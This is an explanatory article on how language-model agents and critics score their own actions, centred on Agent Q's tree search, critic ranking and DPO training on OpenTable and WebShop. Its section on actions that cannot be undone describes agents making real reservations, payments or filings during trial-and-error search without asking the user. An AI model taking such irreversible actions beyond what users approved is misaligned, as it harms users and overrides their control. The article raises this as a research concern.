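# How language models score the usefulness of their own actions

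## What does it mean for a model to score its own actions?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece. When software passes the model's commands to a web browser or command line and returns the results, the model can carry out tasks as well as write about them. Researchers call such a model an agent. The same model can also read a list of moves the agent might make next and estimate how much each would help with the user's instruction. Software turns these estimates into numbers called usefulness scores.

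The scores can guide a search in progress and then be discarded, or they can become data for further training. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, complain that the literature often leaves this difference unclear. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, use their scores both ways in an agent that shops and books restaurant tables on websites.

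### One booking, four possible moves

After the user gives an instruction, an agent works in a loop. It reads an observation, such as the content of a web page, and answers with an action, such as a click or a typed entry, usually with some reasoning attached. The website's response becomes the next observation, and the loop continues until the agent reports that it has finished or runs out of steps. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

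One instruction from Putta and colleagues was to book a table for four at the restaurant Cecconi's on 22 May at 7 pm, through the reservation site OpenTable. Suppose the agent has already found the restaurant's page, and the booking form still shows today's date and a party of two. The agent could now

- open the date field,
- open the party-size field,
- press "Find a table" with the default date still in the form, or
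- scroll down the page.

Most people who have booked a table online would avoid the third move and be indifferent to the fourth. Explaining what makes one of these moves more useful than another is harder, and getting a training signal that reflects it is harder still.

### Why the final result is a poor guide to single steps

The simplest signal is the outcome reward, which is given at the end of a trajectory. If the agent booked the right table, the trajectory earns a 1, and otherwise a 0. This reward is attractive because somebody can usually check the result. But tasks can take many steps. Putta and colleagues counted an average of 13.9 steps for a booking on OpenTable, and Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a set-up in which software-engineering agents averaged about 64 turns per task. A single 0 after 64 turns does not show which turn went wrong. Working out how much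 each step contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

A common method of reinforcement learning (training in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them) simply shares the credit out equally. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, runs the same task $G$ times and gives attempt $i$ the credit

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j ,$$

its own outcome reward minus the average of the group. Every step of the attempt receives that same number. Say the agent tries the booking eight times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.25, so each step of a successful attempt gets +0.75 and each step of a failed one gets −0.25. If one failed attempt chose 22 May, set the party to four and then mistyped the phone number, the perfectly good choice of date gets −0.25. If a successful attempt pressed "Find a table" too early, noticed the wrong date and went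 back, the premature press gets +0.75. And if all eight attempts fail, every step gets exactly zero, however close some of them came. *My FAULT* (2026) and *InT* (2026), two papers that propose finer-grained credit, both stress this last case, because failed attempts are where much of the information about mistakes lies.

Giving every step equal credit can still work, because over many attempts good steps appear in successes more often than bad ones. Zhang acknowledges that the method works reasonably well when the model only has to write one answer, but estimates that with 100 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundredth of what it is with a single turn.

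More records do not always help, either. Suppose the booking site has two layouts, each appearing half of the time, and the records don't show which one the agent saw. The agent always opens the date field first on one layout and the party-size field first on the other, and every attempt succeeds. These records fit a world in which date-first works on both layouts, but size-first would have failed on the layout where the agent never tried it. They fit equally well a world in which size-first works on both layouts, but date-first would have failed where it was never tried. Opening the date field first raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first world and lowers it by 50 points in the second. Zhang uses a construction of this kind to show that recorded text, actions and results can be insufficient to determine even whether a step's credit is positive or negative.

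Putting the site back into the same state and trying both actions would settle the question, but agents often cannot do that. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that an agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file, which rules out the repeated trials that researchers use for mathematics problems.

Process feedback attaches a signal to each step. The early evidence for it comes from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right with one that learned to imitate worked solutions by humans. When the answer was chosen by majority vote, the first model got 23.5% of answers wrong and the second 22.3%. But among solutions with a right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step,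 against 11.4% of the second's. The human raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that difference is uncertain. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, and found that a judge trained on step labels was also better at picking out solutions with the right answer than one trained on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because when a label marks the first bad step, the judge doesn't have to find it.

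However, Uesato and colleagues also trained judge models only on final answers, and these models' scores for single steps agreed more with human step labels than with outcome labels. So a model can learn some credit assignment from outcomes alone, at least in grade-school mathematics.

### Four meanings of "useful"

Process feedback requires deciding what a step's score should measure. At least four definitions are in use, and they lead to different scores for the booking form.

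One way to judge whether a step is useful is to check whether it is correct. The annotators for Uesato and colleagues looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that blocks the right solution until someone undoes it. This suits algebra, where a false line stays false. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that actions in agent tasks have no such clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks through to the wrong page can press the back button and lose very little. Correctness also doesn't distinguish between equally valid actions, such as filling in the date first or the party size first.

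Or a useful step might be one that makes visible progress, so that the page now looks closer to a finished booking. A step can be correct without making progress, as Lightman and colleagues found while collecting labels. Their instructions called a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to check, and positive only if it also moved towards the solution. Early in the work, many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

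The two remaining meanings come from reinforcement learning and concern the chance of eventual success. The Q-value of an action is the expected final reward if the agent takes that action now and then carries on in its usual way:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s, a, \text{ then follow } \pi\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, and $\pi$ (the "policy") is the agent's usual way of choosing actions. With a reward of 1 or 0, the Q-value is the probability of success. One could estimate it by starting the agent a hundred times from the page that follows the action and counting the correct bookings.

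The advantage compares the action with what the agent would do on average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the mean Q-value over the actions the agent tends to choose in that situation, weighted by how often it chooses them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the meanings differ. Suppose the agent opens the date field 50% of the time, opens the party-size field 30% of the time, presses the button 10% of the time, and scrolls 10% of the time. With the Q-values below, $V$ is 0.66.

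| Next action | Correct? | Visible progress? | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the date field | Yes | A little | 0.70 | +0.04 |
| Open the party-size field | Yes | A little | 0.70 | +0.04 |
| Press "Find a table" with the default date | No | A lot: bookable times appear | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Scroll down | Harmless | None | 0.60 | −0.06 |

Of the four actions, pressing the button looks most like progress, but it is the worst because the agent may go on to book the wrong day. Scrolling makes no progress, but its Q-value is not far below the best, since the agent can scroll back up to the form.

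A detour can be the best move available. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. If the restaurant took bookings only from members, and the log-in link were at the bottom of the page, scrolling down would have the highest Q-value in the table even though it would show no progress. *StraTA* (2026), which has a model review its own steps against a plan, allows for detours by counting a step as problematic only if it both departs from the plan and fails to advance the task.

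Q-value and advantage never disagree about the order of the four moves, because on a single page the advantage is the Q-value minus a constant. They part company when somebody compares actions from different pages. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe a search that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest Q-values. It retains a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because that step started from a promising position, and drops one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a poor position. Oh and colleagues make a similar point about rewards: a high reward in an easy situation and a moderate one in a hard situation may reflect equally good actions, and the advantage takes the difficulty out. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. All three of these papers use "progress" for the advantage, a change in the odds, which need not show on the page.)

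Both quantities also depend on which agent takes the remaining steps. An agent that always rechecks the date before confirming will recover from the premature button press, so all four moves have Q-values near 1 and advantages near 0. An agent that can almost never complete a booking also has advantages near 0, because its Q-values are all near 0. Setlur and colleagues conclude that neither a very strong nor a very weak agent works well for evaluating single steps.

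The choice of meaning affects results in practice. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels agents' steps as productive or not, and the share of productive steps changes with the rule. On live websites, where each task had a list of checkpoints, 13.7% of steps were productive when only the step that reached a checkpoint counted, and 26–30% were when every step up to the last checkpoint reached counted. On recorded web and phone tasks, the paper compares a strict rule, which required a step to match a human demonstration, with a language model's looser verdict, which accepted harmless exploration and alternative routes. The two agreed on 74–82% of steps. For one agent on the phone tasks, the share of good steps was 68.7% under the strict rule and 87.5% under the looser one. Any figure for how accurately a model scores actions therefore depends on the rule used to label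 them.

Asking a model which action is most useful does not specify which of the four meanings is intended. Putta and colleagues asked their model to rank actions by perceived usefulness for the task, then treated the ranking as expressing an implicit value function, in effect a rough Q-value. This is a reasonable hope, but the prompt does not guarantee it, since a model could just as naturally answer by picking the action that looks most like progress.

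### Who does the scoring

The first scorers were people. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 human labels on steps of mathematical solutions, which few projects could afford. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some human feedback with feedback from a model, which judged harmful answers using a short written list of principles. In 2024 Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models, in which one model writes answers and grades them for its own further training. Putta and colleagues cite both ideas as the source of their step scores. Zhang sees no direct precedent in older reinforcement learning for a critic that can evaluate a half-finished task in plain language.

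A critic is a model that judges actions instead of choosing them. "Self-critique" can refer to several quite different pairings of critic and actor.

In the simplest case, the same model proposes actions (as the actor) and scores them (as the critic), and only the prompt differs. In Zeng and colleagues' setup, if GPT-5.4 proposes a click, GPT-5.4 also estimates, before the click happens, the probability that it will advance the task. Training the actor later would also change the critic, unless someone kept a separate copy to do the scoring.

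Putta and colleagues started their actor and critic from the same model, then trained the actor and left the critic frozen. At first the model is judging itself, but after some rounds of training the setup is closer to an old version judging a new one. They accordingly refer to both self-critique and a separate critic model.

In the same system, Putta and colleagues used a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4-V, to decide whether a booking had succeeded. GPT-4-V could read the final screenshot, and they found that this made the verdicts noticeably more accurate than those of the actor's own base model, which they had also tried. Calling the whole system self-critique is therefore misleading, because only the step scores came from a self-critic, and the outcome reward came from a different model. If the actor misreads the default date as 22 May, a critic with the same weights may well misread it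 in the same way, whereas a different model has at least a chance of making different mistakes.

Scoring an action also differs from rewriting it. Given the premature press of "Find a table", a scorer returns a number such as 0.4 and leaves the action alone, while a reviser returns a new action, such as "open the date field first". Zeng and colleagues distinguish their method from self-refinement on these grounds, since refinement is meant to produce a better action and their critic an accurate probability. One can check the score directly, because about 40% of all actions that received 0.4 should turn out to be productive. But scoring adds no new options. If all four candidate moves had been bad, the scorer would still have ranked one of them first, and only a rewrite could have supplied a better one.

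## How did Agent Q use a model's ranking of its own actions?

Agent Q was an attempt to get feedback on single steps without paying people to write it. The start-up MultiOn built it with researchers at Stanford, and Putta and colleagues described it in a 2024 workshop paper and a longer version that August. The system explores a website by trial and error, has a language model rank the actions it considered, and then trains the agent to prefer the better ones. The exploration method came from game-playing programs and the training method from work on chatbots. The team provided the least documentation for the ranking, which is the part that depends on a model's evaluation of its own actions.

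### Ranking by repeated choice

A web agent can't list every possible action the way a chess program can list every legal move, because it can type any text into any field. Agent Q instead samples $K$ candidate actions from the actor on each new page. Samples from one model tend to resemble each other, so Putta and colleagues used a high sampling temperature (which makes unlikely words more frequent) and instructed the model to be creative. In their shopping experiments, $K$ was 3 or 5.

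The critic then receives the list, with written feedback on each candidate. Under its prompt, which the workshop paper prints, the critic must reflect on the feedback and then choose one candidate. It replies in JSON, a standard text format for data, with two entries. The "reasoning" entry holds an explanation, and the "ranking" entry, despite its name, holds a single whole number that identifies the best action. It remains unclear which model writes the feedback and from what prompt.

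To build the ranking, software deletes the critic's chosen action from the list and asks again, until every action has a place. For the four moves on the booking form, the critic might choose the date field, then the party-size field, then scrolling, which leaves the premature press of "Find a table" in last place after three questions. In a later online lesson, Putta and colleagues give an example from the start of a booking, where the critic puts going to OpenTable's home page first, then searching for the restaurant, then setting the date and time.

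This procedure makes each reply easy to check because it is a single number, whereas a full ordering can omit an action or list one twice. But the critic still has to compare the whole list at once when it answers the first question, and later work suggests that weak models do this badly. Extra candidates seem to help only to the extent that the critic can tell which are better. *Mid-Harness* (2026) tested agents that work on a command line. When the small model TMAX-9B chose among its own candidates from a full list, doubling the list from four to eight raised the success rate only from 49.32% to 51.02%. A much stronger critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better with the same format, and comparing candidates two at a time worked better than the other methods in the test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a different scoring method and found steady gains from longer lists, with success on the agent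 benchmark TauBench rising from 48.7% with one candidate per step to 55.7% with nine.

### Trying the actions out

In addition to the critic, Agent Q uses Monte Carlo tree search to try actions on the site and record how the attempts end. Each page the agent reaches is a node in the tree, and each candidate action is a branch.

The search starts at the first page and follows the most promising branches until it comes to a page it hasn't explored. There it samples $K$ new actions. It takes one of them and lets the agent carry on in its usual way until the task ends, which is called a rollout. The search then takes the outcome reward $R$ back up the path and updates the value of every action on it:

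$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{Q(s,a)\,N(s,a) + R}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a)+1 .$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried action $a$ on page $s$, so $Q(s,a)$ is the share of those attempts that succeeded. This update is called backpropagation, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name for training neural networks. The workshop version also discounts the reward, so an action many steps before the end receives a smaller reward than one near the end.

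To decide which branch is most promising, the search uses a rule called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound":

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{1+N(s')}}\, \right].$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to the current page, $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the page the action leads to, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have worked, while the second favours actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as the visits add up.

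Suppose seven rollouts have passed through the booking form. Three opened the date field, and two of those succeeded. Two opened the party-size field, and one succeeded. In another, the agent pressed "Find a table" too early, noticed the mistake and still succeeded. In the last, it scrolled down and failed. With $c = 1$, the UCB1 scores are 1.36 for the date field, 1.31 for the party size, 1.99 for the premature press and 0.99 for scrolling, so the search tries the premature press again. If the agent now books the wrong day, the value of that action falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and its score to 1.33, just below the date field's new score of 1.39. A lucky success therefore leads to more visits, which eventually correct the action's value. But each visit requires a full booking attempt, so a search on a live website may stop long before the luck has averaged out.

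This is where a critic's opinion ought to help, and in the August version Putta and colleagues describe the ranking as a guide to exploration, since the website gives no reward before the end. However, the UCB1 formula they print contains no term for the ranking. All candidates start with a value of zero, and after that only results and visit counts matter. Perhaps the ranking decided which untried action went first, when the formula can't separate them. The workshop version gives the ranking no role in the search at all and uses it only afterwards, to build training data. (*Agent Alpha* (2026), a later system for general computer use, kept the tree search but changed the selection rule to make use of the highest values found along a path.)

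### From two opinions to one number

After the search, each action has a value from the rollouts, $\tilde{Q}$, and a place in the critic's ranking, which becomes a second value $\hat{Q}$. Putta and colleagues take a weighted average:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\tilde{Q}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}(s,a).$$

The critic has no influence when $\alpha = 1$, and the rollouts have none when $\alpha = 0$. Neither version of the paper gives the value of $\alpha$ or the formula that turns a rank into $\hat{Q}$, although the workshop paper's appendix contains the full algorithm.

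They matter a good deal. The table continues the example after the seven rollouts, with invented values for $\hat{Q}$.

| Next action | Successes | $\tilde{Q}$ | $\hat{Q}$ | Blend, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Blend, $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the date field | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Open the party-size field | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Press "Find a table" with the default date | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
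| Scroll down | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the critic's ranking offsets the lucky success, and the date field scores highest. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the premature press scores well above the date field, and training would teach the agent to make that mistake more often.

The workshop version blends the critic's score with the *total* reward from the rollouts and only afterwards mentions dividing by the number of visits. Taken literally, this would shrink the critic's share as visits accumulate. That would be a reasonable design, because the critic's score matters less once there are rollout results, but the wording may just be loose.

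The system then uses the blended values to form preference pairs, each with a better and a worse action on the same page. Four actions allow six pairs, and the system keeps those that pass a threshold. The main text of Putta and colleagues' workshop paper applies this threshold to the better action's value, but its appendix algorithm and the August version both apply it to the difference between the two values.

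With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a required difference of 0.2, five of the six pairs remain. Only the pair comparing party size with the premature press is dropped. If the Q-values from the earlier table (0.70, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.60) are the true ones, two of the remaining pairs are misleading. One ranks the date field above the party-size field, though the two are equally good. The other ranks the premature press above scrolling, though scrolling is better. The critic ranked that last pair correctly, but one lucky rollout and one unlucky one outweighed its ranking.

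### Training on the pairs

Agent Q trains on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Before DPO, training on preferences usually meant fitting a separate reward model to them and then running reinforcement learning against that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip the reward model.

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers action $a_w$ to action $a_l$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

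$$p(a_w \succ a_l) = \sigma\big(r(a_w) - r(a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The reinforcement learning problem is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before training. The best policy for that problem has a known form, $\pi^{*}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

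$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z ,$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z$ is the same for both actions, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The reward disappears from the problem, and what remains is a loss that involves only the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right).$$

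Training reduces this loss by making the preferred action more likely, and the other less likely, than they were under the reference policy.

Agent Q first applied DPO to whole trajectories, pairing a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task. Such pairs don't show which actions led to the success or failure, which is the credit assignment problem. Pairing two actions from the same page avoids this problem because everything before the choice is identical.

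When Putta and colleagues collected new data in every round and trained on it straight away, the results were unstable. Training on a store of past attempts worked better. For each stored action, they kept the probability the model had given it at the time and used that as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so they didn't have to hold a second 70-billion-parameter model in memory during training.

### Theorem 1 and its condition

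To justify training on single steps, Putta and colleagues adapt a theorem from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024). Their Theorem 1 assumes that on every page, preferences between actions follow the Q-values:

$$p(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) \propto \sigma\big(Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a_l)\big).$$

Then the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the best policy for the reinforcement learning problem:

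$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

In the booking example, the agent initially chose the four actions 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the time. With the true Q-values and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem's policy would choose them about 59%, 36%, 0.6% and 4% of the time. The premature press nearly disappears, scrolling becomes rarer, and the two equally good actions stay in the same ratio to each other.

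Strictly speaking, a ranking by perceived usefulness doesn't meet the condition. In the mathematics paper that supplied the theorem, the experimenters measured the values. They split solutions into steps, had the model complete them again from each step, and checked the final answers. These estimates contain sampling noise, but they don't rely on the model's opinion of a step. The results also depended heavily on how the pairs were constructed. DPO failed to improve on the starting model when the experimenters paired right and wrong solutions in the standard way, but pairing steps by their measured values produced a gain equivalent to having eight times as much training data.

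Agent Q replaces part of the measurement with the critic's ranking. Putta and colleagues interpret this ranking as an implicit value function, but they report no comparison between the critic's rankings and the actual success rates of the ranked actions, so their interpretation is untested. If the critic ranked actions by visible progress, it would produce preference pairs that favor the worse action, even if the rest of the system worked well.

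The threshold also departs from the theorem's condition, even when the critic is right. Between an action with a Q-value of 0.70 and one with 0.40, the theorem requires the better one to win about 57% of comparisons, since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$. Even a certain success should beat a certain failure only 73% of the time. Agent Q instead always labels the action with the higher blended value the winner. With such one-sided labels, the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two probabilities grows. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts a similar argument by Azar and colleagues, who warned that DPO can drift towards policies that always choose the same action. In the booking example, the agent could end up always filling in the date before the party size for no reason.

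Correct preferences may not be enough if the model starts from a bad enough habit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the match between DPO and reinforcement learning from preferences holds only when

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)} > -\frac{r(a_w)-r(a_l)}{\beta},$$

that is, when the reference policy isn't too strongly inclined towards the worse action. An agent in an online shop might buy something from the first page of results 60% of the time and press "Next" 2% of the time. If pressing "Next" is better by 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the left side is $-3.4$ and the right side $-3.0$, so the condition fails. The DPO loss would fall as soon as "Next" became somewhat more common than before, while the agent still mostly bought from the first page. (The reinforcement learning optimum would also still favour the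 first page here. Yang and colleagues regard that as a legitimate compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference.) This is close to a real failure in the shopping experiments, where the agent trained with DPO nearly always looked for the best match on the first page of results.

I would not conclude from any of this that the method can't work.

A pair is useful as long as it ranks the better action above the worse one, and most pairs may well do so. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that Agent Q's method works, so the evidence for it is its results. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) is stricter. It uses a scoring model only to pick candidate steps, then reruns the task from each one with an alternative action, and keeps a pair only if the alternative turns the failure into a success. This requires more rollouts and discards every step that fails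 the test.

### Results on OpenTable

The main test was booking tables on the live OpenTable site, with Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, as the starting point. Putta and colleagues report these success rates:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B without further training | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o without further training | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned on successful attempts | 67.2% |
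| DPO on whole trajectories, outcome only | 71.8% |
| Tree search and DPO on action pairs, no AI feedback | 75.2% |
| The same with AI feedback (Agent Q) | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned model with tree search at run time | 84.3% |
| Agent Q with tree search at run time | 95.4% |

In its announcement, MultiOn emphasized the rise from 18.6% to 81.7% after a single day of data collection. Most of that rise, 48.6 points, came from imitating successful attempts, which involves no ranking. The clearest evidence for the critic is the rise from 75.2% to 81.7%, where the AI feedback is the difference between the two set-ups. Adding that feedback removed about a quarter of the remaining failures. The gain is worthwhile, but it comes from one website and, according to the workshop paper, a single round of training.

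Search at run time helped more than the critic did, adding 17.1 points to the fine-tuned model's score and 13.7 to Agent Q's. In their online lesson, Putta and colleagues describe 81.7% as the result "without including MCTS" (Monte Carlo tree search). The model didn't use MCTS at run time, but it had learned from data that the tree search collected.

GPT-4-V judged success by checking whether the agent had set the date and time, set the party size, entered the user's details and pressed the button to complete the reservation. Its errors would affect both the training data and the reported scores. If the search at run time also took its rewards from GPT-4-V, the 95.4% score would be especially vulnerable to these errors, because a search for attempts that GPT-4-V marks as successful will also find failed attempts that it marks as successful by mistake.

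Putta and colleagues explain the critic's contribution by pointing to mistaken clicks. The agent sees a condensed version of the page in which each button and field has a number, and it acts by writing commands such as "CLICK" followed by a number. They found many cases in which the agent meant to click a particular date or time but wrote the wrong number. Sometimes it recovered later or earned part of the reward anyway, so the rollouts gave only a faint signal that anything was wrong, but the critic could easily mark these actions as bad.

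This explanation is plausible, but it gives little support to the idea of an implicit value function. A model can notice that a command doesn't match its stated purpose without estimating the chance of a successful booking. This is closer to checking correctness, the first of the four meanings of "useful". The workshop paper also shows a subtler failure, in which the agent changes the date in the site's search bar without realizing that the reservation still has the old date. In that case the command matches its purpose but the belief behind it is wrong, so a critic would need to understand the page better than the actor did.

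### A much smaller gain on WebShop

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find a product that fits a description. The starting model was xLAM, a version of the open model Mixtral already trained on agent tasks. It succeeded 28.6% of the time, and fine-tuning on successes raised this to 31.3%. In the workshop version, DPO on whole trajectories reached 40.6%, and the tree search with action pairs reached 42.03% using three candidates per page and 42.4% using five. In the August version, the gain over ordinary DPO is only 0.9 points.

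Putta and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tasks. WebShop takes 6.8 steps on average, about half as many as OpenTable, which they consider few enough for the model to work out from the outcome alone which steps deserve credit. This fits the general argument that process feedback should matter more as tasks get longer. In the workshop version, however, they draw nearly the opposite conclusion from WebShop. They state in bold type that the DPO agent could not learn full credit assignment from outcomes, and give this as a reason for adding search and AI feedback. The effect of length can't be isolated from only two environments, which also differ in the starting model, the type of prompt and the range of possible actions.

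The August version also gives two WebShop results for ordinary DPO, 40.6% in the text and 37.5% in a chart. The 3.1-point difference is larger than any gain from step-level feedback on this task.

The two versions describe the critic differently. The workshop paper names Llama 3 70B, while the August version has the base model rank its own actions. On OpenTable these descriptions are compatible, because the actor began as Llama 3 70B. On WebShop they conflict, because the base model was xLAM. If Llama 3 ranked xLAM's actions, one model was judging another, and the result isn't evidence about self-critique. Other teams train the critic instead of leaving it frozen, as *Digi-Q* (Bai et al., 2025) did for agents that operate phones.

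### Has anyone repeated it?

These results are from 2024 and used a model that is now several generations old. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the OpenTable experiments. A group called Sentient Engineering has released open-source code based on the work of Putta and colleagues, but code alone doesn't confirm the success rates. *ExACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests a related but different method, a tree search for web agents that adds reflection.

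The closest thing to a replication of Agent Q is *CodeQ* (Tathagata Debnath, 2026), which cites it as inspiration and combines tree search and DPO in a small model that repairs faulty programs. After two rounds of training, the share of bugs the model fixed rose from 43.9% to 55.6% in a single attempt and from 81.3% to 92.0% with search. The trained model was tested on 72 problems without search and 50 with it. These results support combining search with preference training, but they don't test the model's ranking of its own actions, because CodeQ scores candidates by running the programs against tests. Debnath also found that the "better" and "worse" answers were identical in 38% of the preference pairs, and had to remove those pairs before training would work reliably.

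### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent using tree search learns by making mistakes. These are harmless in a simulated shop, but on a live site a rollout may end in a real reservation. Putta and colleagues warn that the agent may make many errors during its search that are hard to reverse, especially when it handles emails, payments or official filings. They conclude that this limits the websites where Agent Q can safely operate, and that it may need additional safety critics and human involvement in training.

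Agent Q's prompt ranks actions by usefulness, but a safety critic would need a different criterion. Paying a non-refundable deposit may be the most useful next step towards a booking, and a critic that ranks by usefulness would be right to put it first. That ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should pay without asking the user, or whether it should pay five times during a search to find out which attempt works best.

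One response is to rank several possible actions before taking any of them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that use models of their environment, describes systems that do this. CUWM, for example, predicts in words how each action would change the screen, generates a screenshot from that prediction, and carries out only the action whose predicted result best fits the goal. This avoids trial bookings, but it relies on a model's prediction of what the website will do.

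## How does a model give a score to a single action?

Agent Q's critic ranks the possible actions on one page. The top-ranked action can still be bad if the others are worse, and the rankings don't show whether the second-ranked action on the booking form is better than the top-ranked action on the search page. A pointwise score avoids both problems, at least in principle, because the critic gives each action a number on its own.

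Some methods ask the model to judge the action and turn its reply into a number. Others use the probabilities that the model already computes when it writes. Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, so many of the success rates below come from models much weaker than today's.

### Before or after the action

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a web agent whose critic receives the user's instruction, the latest screenshots, the agent's previous actions and the address of the current page. The older screenshots matter when, for example, the product now on the screen has to be the one that was second in its row on an earlier page. By contrast, in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) gave the model only the current arrangement of blocks in a stacking puzzle, without the earlier moves,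 so the last few steps looked like new, short puzzles. This works because the arrangement contains everything that matters for the next move. A web page may lack some of that information. For example, a blank booking form looks the same whether or not the agent has already submitted it.

The critic can also judge an action before or after the agent takes it. In Zeng and colleagues' setup, the critic gives its probability before the agent clicks. Koh and colleagues let the agent act first and then score the page it lands on. In Hao and colleagues' system, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), the model predicts the result of each action, and the search continues from that prediction.

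A score given beforehand estimates the action's Q-value, while a score given afterwards estimates the value $V$ of the page that followed, $s'$. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the two are related by

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Suppose that opening the date field works 90% of the time and leads to a page with a value of 0.75, but 10% of the time the site freezes and the value drops to 0.25. The Q-value is then $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. A perfect critic would give 0.70 before the click and either 0.75 or 0.25 after it. The later score is better for deciding where to go next, because it describes the page the agent has reached, but it is worse for training, since one freeze would teach the agent to avoid a sensible click.

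The timing of the score also affects which mistakes a critic can catch. If the critic scores the premature press of "Find a table" before it happens, it has to predict that the site will search with the default date. Afterwards, the screen shows the wrong date, but it also shows a list of bookable times, which looks like progress.

Scoring actions afterwards requires the agent to take each one. Koh and colleagues worked on copies of websites, where the agent could go back by resetting the site and replaying its earlier actions. The browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. To reduce the number of resets, their search gives each newly reached page the score of the page before it until the search returns to the new page, so different actions from the same page start with equal scores. For live sites, they suggest a classifier that would stop the search from taking actions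 such as placing an order.

### Numbers and words

The simplest format is a stated rating. If the critic rates opening the date field 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, software can convert this to $(7-1)/(10-1) = 0.67$. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade short passages on such a scale and averaged five ratings for each. The five ratings usually agreed closely, with a standard deviation of about 0.56 points.

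Another method is to ask the model for a probability directly. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) adds a field to the model's answer format for the probability that the answer is correct. The extra field can change the answers themselves, so the paper grades those answers separately. Their accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.81 without the field. An agent that has to write a score next to each action might likewise choose slightly different actions.

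Yao and colleagues scored actions with words instead of numbers in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is $(10-4) \times (13-9)$. GPT-4 proposed one operation at a time and then judged whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It judged each proposal three times, and the search kept the five best candidates at every step. In May 2023 this method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 reasoned straight through to an answer. Keeping only the best candidate at each step solved 45%. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), which also relies on the model's own estimates but searches differently, reports 81%.

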